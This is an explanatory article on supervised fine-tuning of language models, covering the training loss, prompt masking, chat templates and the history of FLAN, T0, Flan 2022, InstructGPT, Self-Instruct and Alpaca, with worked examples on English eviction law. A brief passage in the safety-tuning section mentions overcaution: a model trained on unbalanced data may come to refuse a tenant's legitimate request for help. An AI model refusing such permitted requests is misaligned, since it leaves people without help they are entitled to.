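# Uses of supervised fine-tuning in language models: instruction tuning, domain adaptation and safety tuning

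## How supervised fine-tuning works and what it is used for

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model further on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with target answers, to make the model more likely to give those answers. It comes after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Instruction tuning uses demonstrations of many tasks, each stated as an instruction, to make a model follow instructions, including ones that were not in its training data. Domain adaptation can use demonstrations from a field such as medicine or law to fit a general model to that field's facts, language and formats. Safety tuning uses demonstrations of good responses to harmful, risky or ethically difficult requests.

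Writers use the term "instruction tuning" differently. *Post-training*, a draft textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), treats it as another name for SFT. *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), lists instruction tuning, domain adaptation and safety tuning as separate uses of SFT. The survey's usage is more helpful because the three uses differ mainly in their demonstrations, and the training procedure hardly changes.

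### Why a base model does not simply answer

In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) at every position in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. Nobody has to label the text, since it already shows which token comes next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, point out that a network can learn a lot this way, since it needs some arithmetic to predict the last word of "The square root of 4 is 2" and a fact about Virginia Woolf to predict the author of "A Room of One's Own". A model that has been pretrained but not yet trained as an assistant is called a base model.

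A base model continues text, and the most likely continuation of a question is not always its answer. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter gives the example "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with "What is the capital of Germany?", as in a list of quiz questions. Jurafsky and Martin give two similar examples from early work with GPT. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it produced an English sentence in which the dog crossed the road. Both outputs are plausible continuations of a document, so neither shows that the model lacked the French or the history needed to answer.

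Careful prompting partly solves the problem, because a base model can often answer a question that is formatted as the right kind of document. If the user writes "Q:" before a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* and "A:" after it, the likely next tokens are "Charles" and then "Darwin", since an answer usually follows in documents with that layout. SFT removes the need to format requests this way.

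### The loss

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the target answer. At each position the model assigns a probability to the correct token, given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. The SFT loss adds up the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token to which the model gives probability 1 adds nothing, and an unlikely token adds a lot. Suppose the prompt is a question about how much notice a landlord must give, and the target answer is "Four months" followed by a marker that ends the answer. That makes three tokens. Say the model gives "Four" a probability of 0.5, then "months" 0.25 (with "weeks" taking much of the rest), then the end marker 0.8. With natural logarithms the loss is

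$$0.693 + 1.386 + 0.223 = 2.303,$$

or 0.768 per token. The three probabilities multiply to 0.1, which is the model's probability for the whole answer, and 2.303 is just −log 0.1. Lowering the loss and raising the probability of the whole demonstration are therefore the same thing. Training computes how each of the model's weights affects the loss and nudges them all in the direction that reduces it. If a few updates lift "months" from 0.25 to 0.5 and leave the rest alone, the loss falls to 1.609.

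Over a whole dataset, *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides the total by the number of answer tokens, not the number of demonstrations. Every token then has the same weight, so a long answer counts for more than a short one, which matters when a dataset mixes the two. If a dataset contained only a 300-token legal explanation and the three-token answer above, the explanation would supply 300 of the 303 terms.

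SFT uses the same loss formula as pretraining, but usually masks the prompt instead of counting every token. The model still receives the prompt as input, but the prompt's tokens add nothing to the loss, because users will write the prompts and the model only has to learn the replies.

Masking is a convention and has not been proven optimal. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) trained 525 models from five starting models and three instruction datasets, varying the weights on prompt and answer tokens between 0 and 1. Standard masking never gave the best average score over five benchmarks. The best weighting beat it by an average of about 6.55 percent in relative terms, usually with a low or moderate weight on the prompt and somewhat less than full weight on the answer. Some of that gain must be luck, because the best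 of 35 weightings was chosen for each model and dataset using the same benchmarks that measured the gain, then compared with a single fixed weighting. The gains were also uneven, exceeding 10 percent in six of the fifteen model and dataset combinations and falling below 5 percent in the other nine. The results don't support removing the mask altogether, since full weight on both prompt and answer, as in pretraining, was best in only one combination.

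### Templates, forced prefixes and two neighbouring methods

A chat template converts a conversation into the single sequence of tokens that the model reads. It wraps each message in special markers and labels it with a role: "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model. The sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model generates from there until it produces an end marker. Because the end marker is among the target tokens in training, the model learns from the demonstrations when to stop as well as what to write. In an exercise in The RLHF Book, readers fine-tune a base model of one billion parameters on human-written demonstrations. Before training, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred updates, it gives concise answers that end cleanly. For conversations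 with several turns, developers compute the loss on either every assistant turn or only the last one, and mask the user's turns in both cases.

SFT also resembles pretraining in using teacher forcing, which means that at every position the model receives the correct preceding tokens, even if it would have written different ones. Suppose the model would have begun its answer about notice with "Two". During training, the second term of the loss is still the probability of "months" after "Four". In use, the model has to continue from its own "Two". Zhao and colleagues regard this mismatch as the main structural weakness of SFT. Mistakes that arise only when a model continues from its own text may never occur in the demonstrations, so training on the demonstrations does not directly correct them.

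Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own text. The model writes answers, each answer receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward may come from a second model trained on human preferences or from an automatic check of correctness. RL usually follows SFT.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, reduces the computing resources needed for the same training. It freezes the model's existing weights and trains a small add-on to them. Han and colleagues write the adapted weight matrix as $W_0 + BA$, where $W_0$ is the original matrix and $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices that hold far fewer numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an add-on of rank 8, the trainable part is about 0.4 percent of the size of the original. Developers can use LoRA with any kind of demonstration.

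Even without LoRA, SFT changes a model's weights more gently than pretraining does. According to the RLHF Book, the developers of the open model OLMo 2 set a peak learning rate (which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights) of 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in SFT, thirty times smaller.

### Three demonstrations about eviction

English eviction law shows how the uses differ, partly because it changed so recently. From 1 May 2026 landlords can no longer use the "no fault" procedure known as section 21, according to the UK government's *Renters rights act overview for tenants*. To evict a tenant, they need a reason from a set list, known as grounds. A developer might write the following demonstrations about this law.

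In one example for instruction tuning, a tenant pastes in a page of official guidance about landlords who want to sell, and asks for the notice period in two sentences. The target answer is "Your landlord must give you four months' notice. They cannot evict you for this reason within the first 12 months of a new tenancy." Both facts are in the pasted text, the government's *Grounds for possession guidance for landlords and letting agents*, so the answer adds no legal information. The example trains the model to fit its reply to the request by finding the relevant lines, writing two sentences and stopping there. The lesson would be the same if the pasted page were a recipe. This is why collections such as FLAN cover a wide range of tasks, with more than 1,800 in the 2022 version.

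The domain demonstration's prompt includes no source text. A solicitor asks what notice a private landlord in England must give in order to sell, and under which provision. The target answer is "Four months, under Ground 1A of Schedule 2 to the Housing Act 1988, as amended by the Renters' Rights Act 2025." *Assured tenancy mandatory grounds*, a page by the housing charity Shelter, confirms the statute and the amendment. The model has to produce "Four" and "1A" from its weights because the prompt doesn't contain them. A base model whose pretraining text predates the reform cannot have learned this answer from it, and that text includes a great deal of writing that treats section 21 as current law. The demonstration also teaches how lawyers cite the law, but the few tokens that determine whether the answer is correct make up a small part of it and of its loss. A single prompt-answer pair also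 leaves out exceptions. For instance, social landlords cannot use Ground 1A until 2027, and certain older "lifetime" tenancies fall outside it. Domain demonstrations have to cover such cases, or the model will learn a rule that is wrong for them. A developer can also train the model on the statute as a plain document, without prompts or answers, but this is continued pretraining, not SFT.

In a safety-tuning example, a landlord whose tenant is behind with the rent asks how to cut off her heating so that she will leave. A model trained only on obedient demonstrations has learned to answer how-to questions with a method. The target answer withholds the method and explains why. The tenant would be left without heat, and the landlord might be committing a crime. The *Protection from Eviction Act 1977* makes it an offence for a landlord to persistently withdraw services that an occupier reasonably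 needs if he knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, that this is likely to make the occupier leave. The official booklet *My landlord wants me out* explains that if the tenancy agreement requires him to pay for the supply and he lets it lapse, the council can restore it and bill him. The answer then explains his legal options. He can serve a section 8 notice for rent arrears, giving at least four weeks according to Shelter's *Section 8 notices*, and start court proceedings once the date in the notice has passed. The government's *Form 3A Guidance for landlords* states that the court must grant him possession if he proves a mandatory ground.

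Neither of the other demonstrations could teach that reply, because both reward doing what the prompt requests. The safety demonstration separates the landlord's goal, which is lawful, from the means he proposes. It still depends on domain knowledge, because a humane answer with the wrong notice period would mislead him. The training data also need similarly worded requests that should get straightforward help, such as a tenant asking what she can do about a landlord who has cut off her heating. If the data include his request but not hers, a model may come to refuse both.

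A little evidence suggests that different demonstrations change a model's internals in different ways. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) applied the same SFT procedure to four fresh copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-tuned model, training one each on data for logical inference, arithmetic, safety and tool use. Chopra reports that safety tuning affected the early layers more than the other tasks did. This finding rests on a count of unusual directions of change, with three at an early layer for safety and one for each other task. On a simpler measure, the similarity of the model's internal features before and after training, safety and arithmetic are almost the same (0.898 and 0.894 at the early layer, 0.707 and 0.708 at a late one). The result is only suggestive because it comes from one small model.

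### New behaviour and reweighted behaviour

The eviction demonstrations also differ in how far each lies from what a base model would do anyway. Zhao and colleagues describe this difference in terms of the model's effective support. When a model responds to a fixed set of prompts, each step pairs the text so far with the next token. Nearly any token has some tiny probability of following nearly any text, so the effective support includes only pairs that occur with at least a certain small frequency. Training expands the support when new pairs rise above this threshold, so that the model now does things it practically never did. Training reshapes the policy (the model's probabilities for its next tokens) when it mostly moves probability among pairs that were already above the threshold and stay there. Pairs can also drop out of the support, which is one form of forgetting.

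The same SFT loss can reshape a model's existing behavior or expand what it can do. The two-sentence answer to the tenant is probably reshaping, since a base model readily writes short answers when the prompt looks like a question-and-answer page. Citing Ground 1A is expansion for a model that has never seen it, but if the pretraining text includes the reform, the same demonstration may only increase how often the model cites it. The landlord's case is harder to classify. Pretraining text contains many advice columns that talk people out of bad ideas, but replies that decline, give the legal reason and explain the lawful procedure may be rare enough to count as new.

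Whether a change counts as reshaping or expansion depends on the probability threshold for including an output in the model's support. Suppose a model usually completes a sentence about the notice period with "two" and occasionally with "four", and training teaches it the current law by swapping those frequencies. With a low threshold, both words were already in the support, so the change counts as reshaping, as a change of tone would. With a higher threshold that excludes "four", it counts as expansion. Zhao and colleagues accept that cases overlap and offer the distinction as a way to compare methods, not as a measurement.

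It is most useful for choosing between SFT and RL. RL can reward only what the model writes. If a model almost never cites Ground 1A, there is almost nothing to reward, and someone has to supply the citation in a demonstration or a document. If the model gets it right one time in five, RL can reward those correct citations and becomes a viable alternative to more demonstrations.

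## Instruction tuning on existing datasets: FLAN and T0

The first large instruction-tuning collections took almost all their answers from existing labelled datasets. Language-processing researchers had spent years building these datasets, which pair each input with an answer that people have supplied or checked, such as a film review with a verdict of positive or negative, or an English sentence with its French translation. Around 2018, according to *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou et al., 2023), researchers usually used such a dataset by adding a layer to a pretrained model that turned its internal state into a category number. The resulting model could do only one task, so its input was just the text, such as a film review, without a description of the task.

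Models that generate text changed this, because the task could be stated in the input. In 2020, UnifiedQA converted 20 question-answering datasets to a single format. In April 2021, Natural Instructions reused the guidelines that crowdworkers had followed to build nine earlier datasets, which gave it 61 narrow tasks. Google Research released the larger FLAN project in September 2021, and the open BigScience collaboration released T0, also larger, in October. Both tested whether a model trained on many tasks, each stated as an instruction, could do a kind of task left out of its training.

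### Turning a labelled dataset into instructions

To train FLAN, the model introduced in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) gathered 62 public datasets and sorted them into 12 clusters by type of task. One cluster is natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The tenant paid the rent on Monday" does not imply "The rent is still unpaid", so the answer is no. A dataset might store this example as two strings and a 0. A template consists of a sentence with gaps for the strings ("If ... is true, does it follow that ...?") and a rule that turns the 0 into the word "no". Filling in the template produces a demonstration.

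The team wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset. Up to three of them reversed the task. For example, a dataset of reviews labeled positive or negative also supplied demonstrations of writing a negative review on request.

For tasks with a fixed set of answers, FLAN's prompts end with the word OPTIONS and a list of the permitted answers. Without this list, a model may spread the probability of a positive answer over "yes", "true", "correct" and other wordings, so the probability of "yes" alone would be too low.

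Datasets also differ enormously in size, and sampling examples at random would spend most of the training on the largest few. FLAN takes at most 30,000 examples from each dataset, then samples datasets in proportion to their size but stops counting at 3,000. If dataset $i$ has $n_i$ examples, its share of the training examples is

$$p_i = \frac{\min(n_i,\ 3000)}{\sum_j \min(n_j,\ 3000)}$$

With a cap of 3,000, for example, datasets of 30,000, 3,000 and 1,000 examples have weights of 3,000, 3,000 and 1,000, so training samples them in the ratio 3:3:1, or about 43, 43 and 14 percent of the time. Without the cap, the ratio would be 30:3:1 and the largest dataset would make up 88 percent of the samples. However, the cap also means that the model sees less of the largest dataset. Over 7,000 draws, each example in the two smaller datasets comes up once on average, and each example in the largest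 comes up a tenth as often. T0 used a much looser cap, counting any dataset of more than 500,000 examples as 500,000 divided by the number of its templates.

Wei and colleagues used a strict definition of an unseen task. Some earlier work called a dataset unseen if training had excluded that one dataset, even when it included others of the same kind. To test FLAN on any natural language inference dataset, the team used a model trained on no inference data at all. They also excluded the paraphrase cluster for that test, because deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is so close to inference. Each cluster tested needs its own training run, so FLAN is a family of models, each trained with different clusters held out.

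### What FLAN gained, and where

All the main FLAN models started from LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion parameters. They were compared with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model from 2020. In the zero-shot setting, where a model is given only an instruction, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. It also beat GPT-3 on 10 datasets when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt, known as few-shot. Both counts use the template that scored best on a separate development set, so they slightly overstate how well FLAN would do for a user who writes a single instruction. On RTE, a small inference dataset, FLAN averaged 78.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 7.9 points between templates.

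The comparison with LaMDA-PT is more informative because instruction tuning is most of the difference. On French-to-English translation, the base model scored 7.2 zero-shot on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation. With five worked examples in the prompt, it scored 34.7. FLAN averaged 35.5 with no examples in the prompt and no translation tasks in its instruction tuning. So the base model could already translate, and instruction tuning did roughly what the five examples did by making clear that a translation was wanted. The results differ on ANLI, a deliberately hard inference dataset. On its first round, where guessing gives 33.3 percent, five examples did not help the base model, which scored 39.6 percent without them and 39.0 with them. FLAN averaged 47.7. Here, training on other tasks seems to have added an ability that examples in a prompt could not bring out.

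Instruction tuning helped little with sentence completion. On seven commonsense and coreference tasks, many of which ask for the most likely ending to a text, FLAN beat its base model on only three. On HellaSwag, one of the seven, the score fell from 57.0 to 56.4. Wei and colleagues point out that such tasks already have the same form as pretraining, so an instruction adds nothing.

They then varied the training data. They held out three clusters and added the other seven one at a time. The average held-out score rose with every addition except sentiment analysis, and had not levelled off at seven. They added the clusters in only one order, so the results cannot show which kinds of task help which. Using four datasets per cluster instead of one raised the score by almost 10 percent. Using ten templates per dataset instead of one made hardly any difference, which surprised the team, since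 they had written ten to stop the model from overfitting to any one wording.

To test whether FLAN's gains came from the instructions or just from training on many tasks, the team retrained the model twice without instructions. One version trained on bare inputs and outputs ("The dog runs." followed by "Le chien court."), and the other had a label naming the task and dataset in front of each input. Over four held-out clusters, ordinary FLAN averaged 55.2. The bare-input version averaged 37.3, but it was bound to do poorly because its training had included no instructions and the test did. The labelled version is a fairer comparison. It averaged 46.6 when tested with instructions and 47.0 when tested with labels, about 8 points below FLAN.

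Instruction tuning improved the performance of the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters on held-out tasks, but made those with 8 billion, 2 billion and 422 million worse. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning about 40 training tasks had filled the small models' capacity. If so, only organisations able to run very large models would benefit from instruction tuning.

### T0 and its pool of prompts

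A month after FLAN, T0, a model with 11 billion parameters, also did well on held-out tasks. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) started from T5, an encoder-decoder model. The encoder reads the whole prompt, relating each word to the words before and after it, and the decoder writes the answer. GPT-3 and LaMDA-PT are decoder-only models, which relate each word only to the words before it. T5 had also learned by filling in gaps in text, a method called masked language modelling, before a shorter period of next-token prediction.

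Thirty-six contributors at 24 institutions responded to an open call and wrote the prompt templates in a shared tool. Their collection, the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), held 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets when the paper appeared. The main rule was that a fluent English speaker new to the task should understand the prompt. Otherwise, the organisers encouraged contributors to be creative. In one template for a paraphrase dataset, the speaker runs a question-and-answer website and wants to know whether two posted questions are the same and can be merged.

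T0 was trained on 39 datasets. The team held out four tasks at once: inference, sentence completion, coreference resolution (working out what a pronoun refers to) and word sense disambiguation (deciding whether a word means the same in two sentences). This let them test a single model on all four. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 held-out datasets.

T0's score on each dataset is the median over all its prompts, while GPT-3's published score comes from a single prompt. When the T0 team ran GPT-3 on RTE with T0's ten prompts, the one that matched GPT-3's published prompt scored 58.8 percent, and the other nine had a median of about 53, barely above guessing. T0's median was 81.2. T0 scored below GPT-3 only on HellaSwag and Winogrande, both of which are close to sentence completion. Removing the instructions raised T0's median on HellaSwag from 33.7 to 57.9 but made no real difference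 on Winogrande. The HellaSwag result fits FLAN's finding that instructions are useless there and suggests that they can lower scores.

The team also tested whether varied wording helps, measuring the median score across prompts and the spread between the 25th and 75th percentiles. A smaller spread means that a user's choice of words matters less. Training with a single prompt per dataset provided much of the benefit, raising the median on RTE from 51.8 to 79.2. Going from one prompt to an average of 5.7 raised the median on 8 of the 11 datasets and narrowed the spread on 7. Adding reversed tasks, for an average of about 8 prompts, improved both again on most datasets. Adding more training datasets narrowed the spread less consistently. Going from 39 to 49 raised the median on all five held-out datasets in that comparison but narrowed the spread on only one.

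### Why the two projects disagreed

The FLAN and T0 results conflict on two points. Extra prompt templates helped T0 but had almost no effect on FLAN. FLAN's training made small models worse, while Sanh and colleagues report gains even at 3 billion parameters, though these are uneven across tasks. The 3-billion-parameter T0 has a median accuracy of 64 percent on RTE and 85 percent on StoryCloze, where guessing gives 50 percent, but it scores at or near the guessing rate on all three rounds of ANLI, on Winogrande and on word-sense disambiguation.

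Sanh and colleagues offer two explanations: the type of base model and the greater variety of their prompts. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) tested the first in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* They pretrained models from scratch with different combinations of architecture and objective, on the same 168 billion tokens, then tuned them on T0's training data. Before tuning, the left-to-right decoder did best and the encoder-decoder trailed. After tuning, the encoder-decoder with masked pretraining came first, by a wide margin on T0's test tasks and a narrow one on a broader suite. However, the encoder-decoder had 11 billion parameters and the decoders had 4.8 billion, because the comparison matched computation rather than size.

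This partly explains how T0 could compete with a model twelve times larger, but not why FLAN's training made small models worse. The amount of training may also have mattered. FLAN was tuned on about 246 million tokens (30,000 steps of 8,192), while Wang and colleagues, who followed T0's settings, used 13 billion, about fifty times as many. None of these experiments varied the amount of training separately.

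### From 62 datasets to 1,800 tasks

In 2022 Google merged most of the existing collections into Flan 2022. It combines the original FLAN data, P3 and Super-Natural Instructions (a much larger successor to Natural Instructions) with some dialogue, programming and reasoning data, for a total of 1,836 tasks. Google used it to train Flan-T5, based on the same model family as T0, and Flan-PaLM, based on PaLM, a decoder-only model with up to 540 billion parameters. Longpre and colleagues worked out which parts of the training method mattered by removing them one at a time when training a 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5.

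Their main held-out tests were MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks on which PaLM had scored below human raters. This standard for held-out tests is looser than FLAN's 2021 rule, under which a test like MMLU would probably not have counted as unseen, because the training data included plenty of other question answering. The table gives zero-shot scores.

| Training data | Tasks seen in training | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard, answered with reasoning |
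|---|---|---|---|
| Full Flan 2022 | 73.8 | 50.3 | 33.9 |
| Without reasoning examples | 73.3 | 47.5 | 18.2 |
| Without reversed tasks | 73.8 | 41.7 | 15.7 |
| Without balanced mixing | 71.2 | 45.4 | 13.8 |
| Without few-shot prompts | 72.5 | 47.3 | 18.6 |

The target answers in the reasoning examples include a reasoning trace, the written steps that lead to the answer. These examples made up a small part of the collection, but without them the score on BIG-Bench Hard fell by almost half when the model had to reason in writing. Reversed tasks did not improve scores on the tasks in the training set, but they added more than 8 points on MMLU, the largest effect in that column. Training a model to also write the question for a given answer apparently helps it generalize, even though it is not tested on that skill. Surprisingly, making just 5 percent of the training prompts few-shot, by including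 worked examples, noticeably improved scores on zero-shot prompts, which contain none.

The failure of small models mostly did not recur when Longpre and colleagues tuned five sizes of T5, up to 11 billion parameters, on random subsets ranging from 8 tasks to the whole collection. MMLU scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tasks, and only the smallest model, T5-Small, peaked before the full collection. T5-Large, with 770 million parameters, was still improving with more than 1,800 tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that 40 tasks use up the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model. Capacity had some effect, because scores on tasks seen in training peaked at around 200 tasks and then fell, though by less in larger models. But the damage to held-out tasks seems to come from FLAN's particular setup. Every model in this experiment was a T5, so it is unclear whether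 small decoder-only models would also avoid the damage.

A dataset's task count can also be a misleading measure of its value. Super-Natural Instructions supplied more than 1,500 tasks by its own count, but when Longpre and colleagues removed it from an equally weighted mixture, the MMLU score fell only from 47.3 to 46.8. The score fell by 2.6 points when they instead removed the part of P3 that FLAN did not already cover, though that part had far fewer tasks. They warn that adding tasks beyond 1,800 may help little without attention to variety and quality.

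Instruction tuning also helped with later, narrower training. When fine-tuned on the same single dataset, Flan-T5 got better results than plain T5 and took fewer steps.

### Whether the models use what the prompts mean

FLAN did worse without instructions, but a model could benefit from having a question in its prompt without using the question's meaning. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested this with more than 30 templates for natural language inference, including sensible ones, irrelevant ones and ones that asked for a different task. One misleading template asked whether the first sentence was grammatical. T0++, the version of T0 with the most training data, scored 78 percent on RTE with this template, the same as with a proper instruction. Every sentence in RTE is grammatical, so a model that answered the question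 would have said yes each time and scored 52.7 percent. T0++ still scored 72 percent when the two sentences were separated by a complaint about Middle English inflections instead of a question. With nothing between the sentences, scores fell much further.

These are striking cases picked from many. On average, T0++ did significantly better with proper instructions than with any kind of bad one, and it was the only model in the study that did. The choice of answer words mattered more than the template. When Webson and Pavlick gave the 3-billion-parameter T0 a few training examples, it learned faster from a misleading question with the answers "yes" and "no" than from a sensible question with the answers "cat" and "dog".

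The argument assumes that people would do badly with such prompts. Two years later, *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) tested this by giving crowdworkers the same kinds of prompt, with sentence pairs for which the misleading task and the inference task have opposite answers. People given an irrelevant remark mostly did inference anyway. With the Middle English line, they scored 79 percent, while T0++ and Flan-T5 both scored 83 percent, so doing well with an irrelevant prompt is not a sign of a defect.

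People and models did respond differently to misleading instructions. People did what the prompt asked. When it asked whether two sentences meant the same thing, they all judged the paraphrase, while T0++ did natural language inference every time. Flan-T5 also tended to do inference across the whole set of misleading prompts. GPT-4 came closer to the human pattern, though unevenly, and on the paraphrase question it did inference every time, as T0++ had.

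Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, examined training instead. They tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 on Super-Natural Instructions, then repeated the training with stripped-down task definitions. These kept only the list of permitted answers for classification tasks and were empty for most other tasks. Scores on held-out tasks barely changed. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because each prompt also contained two worked examples, from which a model can often infer the task.

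Their other result is harder to dismiss. On held-out classification tasks the untuned model scored 12.8 percent, mostly because only 27 percent of its outputs were permitted answers. Tuning on one example per task raised that share to 97 percent and the score to 43, about the same as picking a permitted answer at random (42.6). With 200 examples per task the score reached 52, so on these figures about three quarters of the gain came from learning to give a permitted answer.

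Learning the format cannot explain T0's results, however. Sanh and colleagues took the permitted answer to which the model gave the highest probability, so an untuned model could not lose marks for answering in the wrong form. Untuned T5 still scored close to chance on RTE, and T0 scored 29 points higher. When Kung and Peng also restricted T0 to the permitted answers in their own tests, it scored 51.3 percent, clearly better than chance. The models had learned to do the held-out tasks to some degree, but how much they relied on the instruction to identify the task remains doubtful.

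The models' sensitivity to wording adds to the doubt about whether they understand instructions. *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023) collected instructions for 75 tasks from 36 graduate students in the field. Flan, T0 and Alpaca models did consistently worse with wordings that had not appeared in their training. Adding a loss term that penalises different outputs for paraphrases of the same instruction recovered a modest part of the difference. By contrast, a reader who understood the instructions would cope with a paraphrase but go wrong when the question changed.

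The small number of instructions is a plausible cause. By Kung and Peng's count, FLAN trained on about 380 distinct instructions and T0 on about 390. A model trained repeatedly on the same few hundred can learn to recognise each task without relying much on what the instructions mean. Alpaca, which trained on 52,000, did use the definitions in its test prompts. When Kung and Peng removed them, its score on tasks with free-text answers dropped from 44.4 to 34.8. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and most have 11 billion parameters or fewer. The results are therefore a poor guide to current assistants, though they are more informative about what a model can learn from a few hundred templates.

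### What labelled datasets leave out

Researchers built these datasets to be easy to score, which favours short answers with one correct form. FLAN and T0 both cut off target answers at 256 tokens. FLAN's instructions were typically one sentence long. Wei and colleagues trained FLAN on summarization but did not test it on that task, because most of the documents were too long for the model's input. T0's team left out datasets that involved programming languages or specialist knowledge, such as biomedicine. Neither collection includes conversations like one in which a tenant asks for help with a letter to her landlord and then asks for a politer version.

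The T0 paper reports that T0++ answered "yes" when asked whether the earth is flat, and also when asked whether vaccines cause autism. One-word answers are the right length for most of the datasets it was trained on, but they leave no room for a reason or a correction.

Flan 2022 added some dialogue, but Longpre and colleagues still looked to model-written examples and human feedback for progress on open-ended requests. They noted that models tuned on human feedback did better at such requests but worse at many of the traditional tasks. InstructGPT and Alpaca drew on requests like those users actually make, and people or models had to write the answers.

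## Instruction tuning on written and model-generated answers

For InstructGPT, OpenAI paid people to write answers specially for training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, first trained GPT-3 on these answers and then applied RL, with rewards based on people's rankings of the model's outputs. They also tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data, so the resulting models can be compared directly with the one from the SFT stage.

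About 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, wrote answers to 12,725 training prompts. Customers had typed 1,430 of those prompts into a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. The contractors wrote the other 11,295, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. They invented some tasks and based others on uses that customers had described when applying for access. The prompts were less varied than the total suggests, since the team built several demonstrations from one instruction by changing the worked examples in its prompt. Most answers were short, with a median of 18 tokens for contractors' prompts and 39 for customers'.

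About 57 percent of customers' requests to the model were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, such as a story about a bear at the beach or ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. About 18 percent were for classification or question answering, which dominate the older datasets.

The FLAN and T0 versions of GPT-3 were each trained on about a million examples. Contractors rated them above plain GPT-3, about level with GPT-3 given a carefully chosen prompt, and below the SFT model. In direct comparisons with the SFT model, the FLAN version won about 30 percent of the time and the T0 version about 27 percent. The test somewhat favoured the SFT model because its prompts came from the same source as some of that model's training prompts, though from different customers. But the prompts were also real requests from users, and training on about 13,000 relevant demonstrations produced better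 answers to them than training on about a million benchmark examples. RL then produced another large gain, and contractors preferred the finished InstructGPT to the SFT model 73 percent of the time.

### Self-Instruct: a model writes its own demonstrations

Hiring contractors to write demonstrations is expensive, and InstructGPT's data were private. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write the demonstrations instead and then fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, without using a stronger model.

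The process starts with 175 seed tasks that the researchers and their labmates wrote, each with an instruction and one example. To get new instructions, a program picks eight existing ones, normally six written by people and two by GPT-3, and lists them as "Task 1" to "Task 8". It then adds "Task 9:" and has GPT-3, a base model, continue the list.

GPT-3 then identifies which new instructions are classification tasks, using 31 examples in its prompt. For most other tasks, it writes an input, if needed, and then an answer. That order works badly for classification because the inputs tend to fall into a single category. For a task about detecting grammatical errors, for instance, GPT-3 usually wrote correct sentences. For classification tasks, it therefore writes a label first, such as "ungrammatical", and then an input that matches it.

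The last step is filtering, which adds a new instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing instruction is below 0.7. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and compares its length with the lengths of the texts. "Write a letter to my landlord" and "Write a letter to my boss" share five of their six words, so they score 0.83 and the filter would reject the second. "Write a poem about my landlord" shares only four words with the first, so it scores 0.67 and would pass. Other rules remove instructions that mention images or graphs, answers that repeat the input, and identical inputs with different answers, but no rule checks whether an answer is correct.

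The process yielded 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples for about $600. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 and found that 92 percent had an instruction that described a valid task, but only 58 percent had a correct and acceptable answer.

Training GPT-3 on this flawed data still raised its ROUGE-L overlap with the reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9 on held-out tasks from Super-Natural Instructions. An early InstructGPT model, tuned on human demonstrations, scored 40.8, and GPT-3 tuned on 50,000 of T0's examples scored 37.9. The untuned model scored so low largely because it produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point. A demonstration with a wrong answer can help correct these problems, as long as the answer has the right form and then ends.

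The correctness of the training answers also mattered. Wang and colleagues wrote 252 more instructions for everyday uses such as email and social media, and rated the models' answers themselves. Performance on this test set nearly levelled off after 16,000 training instructions. But when the team kept the training prompts and had text-davinci-003, a later and stronger InstructGPT model, rewrite the answers, the model trained on them did 10 percent better.

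### Alpaca

In *Alpaca* (2023), Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues gave text-davinci-003 the 175 Self-Instruct seed tasks and had it write new instructions and their answers. With a simplified process, they obtained 52,000 demonstrations for less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on these demonstrations. This took three hours on eight graphics processors and would cost less than $100 on most cloud services. Training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" is a form of distillation.

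The five student authors compared Alpaca's and text-davinci-003's answers to the everyday instructions from the Self-Instruct project, without knowing which model had written each answer. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89.

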